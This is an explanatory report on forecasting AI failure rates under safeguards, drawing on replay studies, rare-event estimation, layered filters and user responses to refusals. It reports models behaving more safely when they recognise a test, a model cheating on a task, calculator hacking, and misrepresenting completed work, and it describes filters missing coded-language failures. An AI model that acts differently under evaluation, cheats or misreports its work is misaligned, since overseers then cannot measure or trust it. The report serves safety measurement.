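The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the environment halves the failure rate and the old prompts double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

Williams and colleagues don't discuss these errors in terms of transportability, but the errors correspond to assumptions behind the transport formula. Environment error is a failure of consistency. The replay nominally uses the model that users will get, but if the model's browser works differently in the replay, the replay measures the outcome of a slightly different product.

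Prompt-distribution error comes from a mismatch between the two populations. A model given the same text in the same conditions has the same chance of failing no matter when a user wrote the text. So if the replay includes everything the live model receives, exchangeability of populations is much easier to defend than when the analyst knows only that a message is "sensitive". The mix of prompts can still change, though. The forecast is an unweighted average over the old prompts, so it is right only if the new model's users send a similar mix. If a new feature brings in kinds of prompt that the old deployment never received, positivity of populations fails too.

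For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the live product's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because an operator can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. However, the evidence about prompts comes from successive versions of one product, and prompts might shift more after a bigger change in what the model can do.

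Using more recent prompts may also help. For a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. But the researchers warn that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments made while a model was in use confound this comparison. Failures could rise in a given week because users sent different prompts or because OpenAI changed the model's instructions.

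### A new model is not a new safeguard

That warning matters here because a system prompt can be a safeguard. The study changed the model but not the safeguards, so it provides no direct evidence about how well a replay predicts the effect of removing a filter or rewriting a system prompt. In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) say they measured both the simulated and the real rates with OpenAI's full set of safety systems in place.

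The same design would also work for a change in safeguards. The operator would keep the same model, replay recent messages under the proposed safeguards, and finalize a forecast of the failure rate before making the change. Afterward, it would compare the forecast with the observed rate. Two details would need more thought than they did in OpenAI's study.

A replay must include the information that the safeguard uses. Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers from the conversations to protect users' privacy. An operator can replay such conversations with an ordinary system prompt, but not with a rule that treats high-risk accounts more strictly, as OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 Astra's cyber requests does. That replay would also need each account's risk level at the time of the message.

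The other is the environment. The operator can check this by first replaying the log under the existing safeguards. The chatbot's log contains 121 failures per 100,000 messages. If a replay under the same filtering rule produces only 110, the replay is missing about 9% of failures. If a replay without the filter produces 180, the operator could scale this up to 180 × 121/110 = 198.

This correction assumes that the replay misses the same share of failures with and without the filter. The shares may differ, for example if the failures the filter normally stops depend on a tool the replay lacks. The operator should also make a separate correction for each kind of failure, since OpenAI's forecasts were almost exact for violent wrongdoing but off by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking.

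### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A replay also fails if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues looked for this with GPT-5.2. They compared real conversations, replayed ones and six groups of traditional tests, using three measures:

| Share of cases | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls it an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
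| The model's reasoning mentions that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considers how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The detector also mistook some real conversations for tests, mostly those in which users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. On all three measures, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

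Models can behave very differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they suggest that a test could greatly underestimate a newer model's failure rate.

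Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved safely less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for raised or lowered the success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An operator therefore can't assume that a test gives either a lower or an upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

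Replaying real prompts avoids most of these cues, but the figures above are for GPT-5.2. Newer models may notice more, including small flaws in a replay such as an out-of-date search result. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, GPT-6 Astra mentions being evaluated in its reasoning much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The operator should therefore repeat the comparison between real and replayed conversations for each new model.

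### Tools and longer tasks

An AI agent that writes software may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. A replay needs each of these actions to return what it would have returned originally, but the files have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems, or replaying an agent there without its safeguards, could also cause the harm that the operator wants to predict.

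Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. The second model had access to the original task, a copy of the code from the time, and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some live services.

To test the imitation, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra information and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of it, close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation. The researchers had adjusted the instructions for both the imitator and the judge over eight rounds, so an unfamiliar judge might be better at telling the two apart. They also ran a more direct check by replaying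 GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to the real ones.

A replay of one reply can still miss failures that build up over a long task. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but those experiments came before the case described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In that case, a model trained to work on one problem for a long time failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company concluded that evaluations are most useful when they match real tasks in both type and length.

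Replaying only the last message of each logged conversation also doesn't account for how safeguards affect the conversation leading up to it. Users wrote their later messages in response to what the model said under the old safeguards. Without a system prompt that made the model cautious, for example, they might have stopped sooner or asked for more.

### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't see its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share what they wrote. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all wrote a new final reply for each of 100,000 of these conversations.

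Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's full reasoning can help a grader recognise dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't see it. Hiding it raised the average error for dishonesty and similar failures from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

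Some errors were much larger than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll analysed five models, including the three above, and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of failure they singled out as most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat is a poor match for agents' work, since about two thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages.

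Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging each model's replies to 10,000 prompts. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models with invented scenarios. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). The agreement could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about a model's behaviour in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest another explanation, that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as giving in to users too readily.

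They obtained the replies through each company's API, which lets software send requests to a model. A company may use different safeguards there from those in its own chat product. Outside researchers can add a system prompt or a filter of their own and replay the same messages, but they can't switch off the company's safeguards. To estimate the failure rate without those safeguards, they need special access from the company, as AISI had when it tested the Astra models.

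## How can the rate be estimated when failures are very rare?

Running the model many times and counting failures stops working when failures are so rare that none appear. As with the 299 tests of Hausa messages, passing every run only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. The 95% upper limit on its true rate is still about 1,070 per million.

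Measuring a rate takes many more runs than putting an upper limit on it. For a standard error of 10% of the true rate, the evaluator needs to observe about 100 failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that observing that many would take about 100 billion runs if the failure happens once in a billion runs.

### One failure can decide a weighted estimate

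Weighting for a different safeguard policy makes the problem worse. When only a random 1% of the chatbot's sensitive messages went unfiltered, each of those had a weight of 100, and the estimate depended heavily on chance, as it does even more for rarer failures. Suppose that without the filter, the worst failures would follow 1 in 1,000 sensitive messages and no ordinary ones. Every million messages include 20,000 sensitive ones, so there would be 20 such failures per million messages.

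A log of a million messages would contain 200 unfiltered sensitive ones. About 82% of such logs would have no failures among those 200 messages, so the estimate would be zero. Another 16% would have exactly one, so the estimate would be 100 per million, five times too high.

The upper limit on the failure rate is also higher. An operator who saw no failures among the 200 messages could rule out only rates above about 300 per million. If the filter had been off for all million messages and none had failed, the limit would be 3 per million.

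### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling also uses weights, but the analyst chooses where the data come from. The analyst takes samples from a source that produces many failures, then weights each failure by how likely it was under real conditions compared with the artificial ones:

(1/k) Σ [ p(y_i) / q(y_i) ] h(y_i)

Here k is the number of samples, p(y) and q(y) are the real and artificial probabilities of sample y, and h(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

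Suppose a model writes attack code in 1 of 10,000 replies to a request, a less safe copy does so in 1 of 5, and each harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 100 are harmful. Each of these gets a weight of 1/2,000 to correct for the difference in likelihood, so the estimate for the original is (100 / 2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The original would usually produce no harmful replies in a sample of 500.

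Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the idea to inputs. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and counted a failure whenever the model chose one particular token next. The models always chose their most probable token, so only the randomly generated inputs varied. They established the true rates, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of input. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

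Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods favoured input tokens that made the target output more likely. These methods were more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both approaches beat plain sampling. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the known true rates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those rates in a real deployment. They also point out that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so gives an estimate of zero.

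Wu and Hilton's estimates apply to a fixed model and a fixed distribution of inputs. If an operator adds a filter that blocks some inputs, the analyst can recalculate the estimate by counting only failures on inputs that pass. A new system prompt changes how the model responds to every input, so the analyst has to run the model again.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the request fixed and varied the reply:

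1. They made less safe versions of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations that made harmful replies more likely.
2. They kept these versions close to the original by mixing in its token probabilities, or by switching back to the original partway through a reply.
3. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the version that should give the least variable estimates.
4. They generated 1,000 replies to each request with that version, had an automatic judge identify the harmful ones, and weighted them.

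Angell and colleagues' estimates for 313 harmful requests generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Across their tests, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They also showed that testing only one reply per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it gave 10,000 replies to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

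Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of a request. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%, although 10,000 ordinary replies are too few to check the lower estimate.

The estimate may not apply after the operator adds a safeguard, but the analyst may be able to reuse the replies. If the safeguard filters finished replies, the analyst can set h(y) to 1 only for harmful replies that pass the filter. If it is a new system prompt, the analyst can recalculate p(y) under that prompt. Both methods work only if the replies include enough examples of the failures that remain.

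### Failures that the less safe copy rarely produces

Suppose the less safe copy still writes harmful replies a fifth of the time, but half of the original model's failures are of a kind that the copy produces no more often than the original does. About 97.5% of batches of 500 replies will contain none of these failures and will give an estimate of about half the true rate. The other 2.5% will usually contain just one. That failure has a weight of 1, while the other harmful replies have weights of 1/4,000, so it raises the estimate to about 20 times the true rate.

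Yang and colleagues give a formula for the estimate's variance, relative to the square of the true rate:

(1/N) [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

N is the number of samples, r is the share that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the copy increases the probability of different failures. If the copy makes every failure more likely by the same factor, χ² is zero and the standard error in this example is about 9% of the true rate. If half the failures are no more likely than before, the standard error is over 300% of the true rate. The analyst usually couldn't detect this from the batch, because all the failures in it would have the same weight.

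To estimate the rates of rarer events, Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to produce them, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. Most involved a particular token appearing in the output, so they could calculate the true rates efficiently. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The estimates could still be far off. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average.

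### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that some queries are much more likely to cause failures than others. They estimate each test query's failure probability p and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They fit a straight line relating each of the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test.

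In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the line might look like this:

| Share of queries at least this risky | Failure probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% (measured) | 6.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% (measured) | 4.61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) | 3.07 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% (forecast) | 2.05 |

Each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by two thirds, and the forecast assumes that this continues.

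Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Some forecasts were much worse, and the average error across all test sizes and models was a factor of about 50. About a third of forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

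The overall failure rate is the average failure probability across all queries, not the highest. The method is more useful for judging whether a deployment will have any failures. The chance of at least one is 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability that query i fails and the product is over all queries. If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, 100,000 queries have about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

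The forecast holds the model and the distribution of queries fixed. A new safeguard can change each query's failure probability, and therefore which queries are riskiest. For example, a filter might block the ten queries used to fit the line but miss others that had seemed less risky. The analyst therefore has to measure the probabilities again with the safeguard on, including for queries outside the original top ten.

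### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have an earlier version of a model with less safety training. By mixing the two versions' token probabilities, they can create a series of models that fail more and more often. Reichherzer and colleagues use the formula

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α [ log p_M(u) − log p_N(u) ] − log Z

where u is a possible next token, M is the earlier version, N is the safer one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the safer model, 0 gives the earlier one, and positive values go further in the unsafe direction.

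The logarithm of the failure rate often falls in an approximately straight line with each step toward the safer model. The analyst can therefore measure the rate where failures are common and extend the line to the safer model. If the rate is 10% at one point and 1% one step closer to the safer model, the estimate after two more steps is 0.01%. If each of those two steps cuts the rate only fivefold, the true rate is 0.04%, four times the estimate.

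Reichherzer and colleagues first tried this with Qwen3-8B, which they had trained to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. They measured failures at four points, using 87 times fewer runs than direct measurement. The line came within a factor of about 2.5 of the directly measured rates for both versions. They attribute this accuracy partly to luck. Their full method needs labelled failures from only one point, because the token probabilities of those failures also give the line's slope.

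They tested the full method on 41 failure rates in short coding tasks, some as low as a few per 100,000. With 1,024 labelled runs at each measured point, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct measurements. They also applied importance sampling to the same failures. The table shows five of the 12 cases in which the model wrote a whole function body:

| Directly measured failures per 100,000 | Share of those failures whose code also appeared in the less safe sample | Extrapolation ÷ measured rate | Importance sampling ÷ measured rate |
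|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 720 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the second row, one rare failure with a large weight made the importance-sampling estimate 11 times too high. Importance sampling did better when the less safe sample contained most of the real failures, but an analyst can't check whether it does without measuring the real failures directly. A large gap between the two estimates is still a warning sign.

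These estimates apply to a fixed set of prompts, pair of models and definition of failure. After adding an output filter, the analyst can relabel the sampled failures and count only those that pass the filter, but the line for these failures may have a different slope. After changing the system prompt, the analyst has to run both models with the new prompt and fit a new line.

These extrapolations, like Angell and colleagues' method, need access to the model's internal workings or its full token probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the model's replies. It looks for increasingly severe behaviour in stages and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before, so four stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each would give 1 in 10,000. They developed it partly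 because direct approaches such as OpenAI's deployment simulation become imprecise for very rare failures. But the resulting probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

### When the model and the filter fail on the same inputs

An operator might try to avoid these difficulties by measuring the model and the filter separately and multiplying the results. Suppose the model fails on 0.1% of inputs, and the filter would miss a harmful reply on 5% of inputs. The estimated failure rate is then 0.005%, or 5 failures per 100,000 inputs.

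This estimate is right only if the model's failures are no harder for the filter to catch than harmful replies to other inputs. Suppose 5,000 of every 100,000 messages use coded language that the filter can't read. The model fails on 50 of these and on 50 of the other 95,000. The filter catches all the failures on ordinary language and none of those on coded language, so 50 failures per 100,000 messages get through, ten times the estimate. The operator should have multiplied the model's failure rate by the filter's miss rate on the model's actual failures, which is 50%.

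Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how often two safeguards fail on the same input, which also works for a model and a filter:

p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ]

The failure rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. In the example, a correlation of only about 0.065 makes failures ten times as common as they would be with no correlation. At these rates, ρ can't exceed about 0.14. At that maximum, the filter misses every failure, and 100 per 100,000 get through.

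Adding more safeguards raises the same problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that several layers of protection are no better than one if they all fail in the same conditions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for systems that check an AI agent's actions before they run, using 560 actions that should have been blocked:

| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
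|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, perhaps because they work differently. But no attacker was adapting to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The study also found that improving one check may not improve the whole system. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but did not catch any more of the actions that the AI judges had let through.

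The operator can avoid assuming independence by running the filter on the model's actual failures, if there are enough of them. If the filter catches all of 20 failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, and at that rate 14 failures per 100,000 would get through in the example. A less safe copy of the model can supply more failures, but its harmful replies may be more blatant and easier to catch. The operator therefore has to weight those replies to represent the original model's failures, and weighting can't correct for subtle failures that the copy never writes.

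## What if the safeguard changes what people ask?

Consistency can fail even when the filter is assigned to messages at random. This can happen if "the filter" is several filters, the model behaves differently in a test, one conversation affects another, or users change what they ask after a refusal. Voter and colleagues need consistency for both the log-based and the transported estimate, so comparing the two may not reveal that it has failed.

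### Several safeguards under one name

Suppose half of the chatbot's servers run a strict version of the filter, which lets 0.5% of sensitive messages fail, and the other half run a lenient version, which lets 1.5% fail. A randomised comparison would correctly give an average failure rate of 1% with the filter, for a total of 69 failures per 100,000 messages. That total will rise to 79 if the operator then runs the lenient version everywhere because it is cheaper, or fall to 59 if it runs the strict version everywhere. The estimate is too low whenever the lenient version handles a larger share of sensitive messages in deployment than it did in the comparison.

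VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write the potential outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is the version, such as the surgeon who performs an operation. An analysis that ignores versions estimates

E[Y(a, K^a)]

where K^a is the version each case would get under treatment a. This average is often useful, because a patient may be able to choose surgery but not the surgeon. But *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) points out that it applies only where the mix of versions is the same as in the data.

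An operator that logs which version of the filter each message gets can treat each version as a separate safeguard. However, randomising whether a message gets the filter doesn't randomise which version it gets. If the software sends riskier messages to the strict version, a direct comparison will make that version look worse than it is. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for checking how far unrecorded versions could change a conclusion.

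### When the test changes the outcome

*Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) gives the example of a weight-loss surgery trial whose participants might report a better quality of life simply because their doctors paid them more attention. Similarly, an AI model that detects a test may behave more or less safely than it does in use. This biases an estimate transported from the test to deployment, but not one based on ordinary traffic.

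Evaluators may still be able to measure the filter's effect. The table shows two ways in which a test could make the chatbot more careful with sensitive messages:

| | Real use | Test lowers both rates by 0.5 points | Test halves both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive messages that fail, no filter | 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Sensitive messages that fail, with filter | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total failures per 100,000, no filter | 198 | 188 | 148 |
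| Total failures per 100,000, with filter | 69 | 59 | 59 |
| Failures prevented | 129 | 129 | 89 |

In the middle column, both totals are too low, but the difference between them is correct. In *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024) prove more generally that if taking part in a trial shifts the outcome equally under both treatments, the usual formula gives the correct treatment effect in ordinary care, but not the average outcome under either treatment. A failure rate is an average outcome, so the operator can't get it from such a test.

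In the last column, the difference is wrong, but the filter still prevents 80% of failures on sensitive messages. The operator could combine that percentage with the deployment's count of failures that still occur with the filter on, as in the earlier calculation that divided 19.4 by 0.2. If the test changes behaviour more with the filter than without it, neither approach works.

### When one conversation affects another

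Suppose the operator tries out human reviewers on a random 10% of messages, and they catch 80% of the failures in that sample. The operator would then estimate that reviewing every message would cut total failures from 198 to about 40. But if the reviewers then have ten times as much to read and catch only half of the failures, the total will be 99. The estimate was too low because of what statisticians call interference: each message's outcome depended on how many others the reviewers had to read.

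Interference can also affect the comparison group. Suppose the operator filters a random half of all messages, and some users drop a topic after a refusal. Their later unfiltered messages will be safer than they would have been with no filter, so the estimated failure rate without the filter will be too low, and the filter's benefit will usually look too small. A safeguard that restricts an account after one bad message has the same effect. If refused users repeat their requests instead, the unfiltered half will contain extra dangerous messages, and the estimate will be too high.

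### When users try again or leave

Suppose 1,000 users each ask for something that the model would always provide without the filter. The filter stops 80% of attempts, and users who are refused keep trying until they have made three attempts:

| Attempt | Messages | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 200 |
| Second | 800 | 160 |
| Third | 640 | 128 |
| All | 2,440 | 488 |

The failure rate per message is 20%, as a test of single messages would predict. But 49% of users get what they asked for, so the filter prevents only 51% of the failures that would have occurred without it, not 80%. If users learn from each refusal, the filter prevents even fewer. If they leave instead, an estimate based on the old, longer conversations will be too high.

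Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how refusals affect whether users send another message. A language model may sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, so he compared what users did next in the two cases. He had enough data for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

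Simply comparing users who were refused with users who were answered would have been misleading. For Koala-13b, the gap was 21 points before adjustment and 3 after it, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early anyway. The wording of a refusal may matter too. On one version of GPT-4 Turbo, the drop was 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones, so "refusal" is a treatment with several versions.

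How users respond to a refusal also depends on who they are. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 7.6 points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky conversations. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, though the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. In that group, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Kireyev warns that many of the users in his data were enthusiasts and testers, so an operator should measure how its own users respond.

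### A system that changes its own data

The earlier methods estimate how a new safeguard would perform on the old messages, much as OpenAI made its forecasts by running a new model on the old model's prompts. But in the long run, the operator needs the failure rate on the messages users send once they have adjusted to the safeguard.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such feedback. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank may charge a borrower more interest because it predicts a default, and the extra cost makes default more likely. If θ is a model and D(θ) is the data that result from using it, the model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

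PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is at a stable point if it is the best model for the data it produces, so refitting it on that data would not change it.

Suppose the chatbot's operator makes the filter stricter when it expects more failures. If it forecasts f failures per 100,000 messages, 200 − f/2 occur. Each month, it uses the last count as its new forecast:

| Month | Forecast | Failures |
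|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 150 | 125 |
| 4 | 125 | 137.5 |
| Stable point | 133.3 | 133.3 |

From the second month on, each forecast matches the previous month exactly but is wrong about the next one. The error halves each time.

Some systems have no stable point. If the operator switches the filter on whenever it forecasts more than 100 failures, a forecast of 198 leads to 69 failures. A forecast of 69 then leads to 198, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, and prove that repeated refitting converges if the loss function is suitably well-behaved and

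ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. For a forecast scored by squared error, γ/β is 1, so changing the forecast by one failure must change the outcome by less than one failure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the conditions fails.

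A stable forecast is accurate, but the outcome may still be bad. In the example, failures settle at 133 even though the strictest filter might allow far fewer. Stability also doesn't guarantee the lowest prediction error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk, which is the prediction error measured after the forecast has had its effect.

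### Medical models that spoil their own validation

Suppose a risk model correctly predicts that 5% of the chatbot's sensitive messages will fail. The operator then starts filtering them, and only 1% fail, so the model appears to overestimate the failure rate fivefold. If the operator refits the model to the new log, it will underestimate the risk without the filter, like the earlier predictor fitted to the chatbot's log.

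*Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success* (Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in medicine. A model warns doctors about high-risk patients, the doctors treat them, and an updated model then classifies similar patients as low-risk. The paper proposes predicting the risk without treatment, as marginal structural models do. The problem may also have affected a Scottish score for emergency hospital admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see the previous version's scores and might have acted on them.

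A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure whose predicted chance of survival is 9%. The hospital reserves an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. The death then becomes part of the evidence used to build the next version of the model.

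van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the usual accuracy checks can miss such harm. In their example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts short survival. Those are the patients whom radiotherapy helps most. They now die sooner, and the model becomes better at telling the two groups apart.

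They also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after doctors start using it, the model hasn't changed any treatment that affects the outcome. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In the chatbot's case, if 5% of sensitive messages still failed after the operator started filtering them, the filter would be having no effect on failures.

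### Randomising accounts or periods

An operator can capture how users respond to the safeguard by randomising whole accounts instead of messages and counting failures per account over several weeks. In the example with three attempts, this would give the correct figures of 488 failures with the filter and 1,000 without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar design for medical models, in which a random group of caregivers gets access to the model.

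The drawback is lower precision, because messages from one account tend to resemble each other. In one of Kireyev's datasets, allowing for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times as large, equivalent to shrinking the dataset to about a fortieth of its size. He also notes that such a correction doesn't remove interference.

Randomising accounts isn't enough if users share what they learn or all accounts depend on the same reviewers. The operator can then run a switchback experiment, which randomises periods, such as weeks, between two safeguards and applies the same one to everyone within each period. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) describes how ride-hailing companies can randomise by time, area or user.

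The main difficulty is carryover, where one period's treatment affects the next. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the trade-off between switching often, which keeps the compared periods similar, and using longer periods, which lets old effects fade. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), the best design for a ride-hailing company is to randomise about every two hours when a treatment's effects last two hours.

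Users of a chatbot may take days or weeks to adjust, so the periods would have to be much longer. An operator that randomises weekly for 20 weeks might collect 20 million messages but would have only 20 independent assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) explains that the analyst may also have to discard the first part of each period. The paper provides tests for carryover and for anticipation, in which behaviour changes before the treatment does. No schedule of short periods can measure habits that take months to form, or knowledge that users keep after the safeguard is switched off.

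### Measuring again after the change

The operator should also measure the mix of messages again once the new safeguard is running. Suppose the operator extends the filter to every message, expecting 69 failures per 100,000, but repeated requests raise the sensitive share from 2% to 4%. At the old failure rates, the total becomes 88, with 40 failures from sensitive messages and 48 from the rest. If the sensitive messages have also become harder, so that 2% of them fail instead of 1%, the total is 128. Measuring the mix again would reveal the larger share of sensitive messages but not their higher failure rate, so the operator also has to grade a fresh sample of replies.

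In a simple before-and-after comparison, a change caused by a new model version or a busy news week can look like an effect of the filter, so the operator should keep a randomly chosen group of accounts on the old safeguard for comparison.

Until it has such data, the operator should claim only a short-run rate of 69 failures per 100,000 messages like those users sent before the change. Kireyev suggests repeating his measurements about every three months. The operator can use the randomised accounts to check whether that is often enough. If the gap in failures between the two groups narrows from week to week, users may already be adapting, and the first week's estimate no longer describes the deployment.
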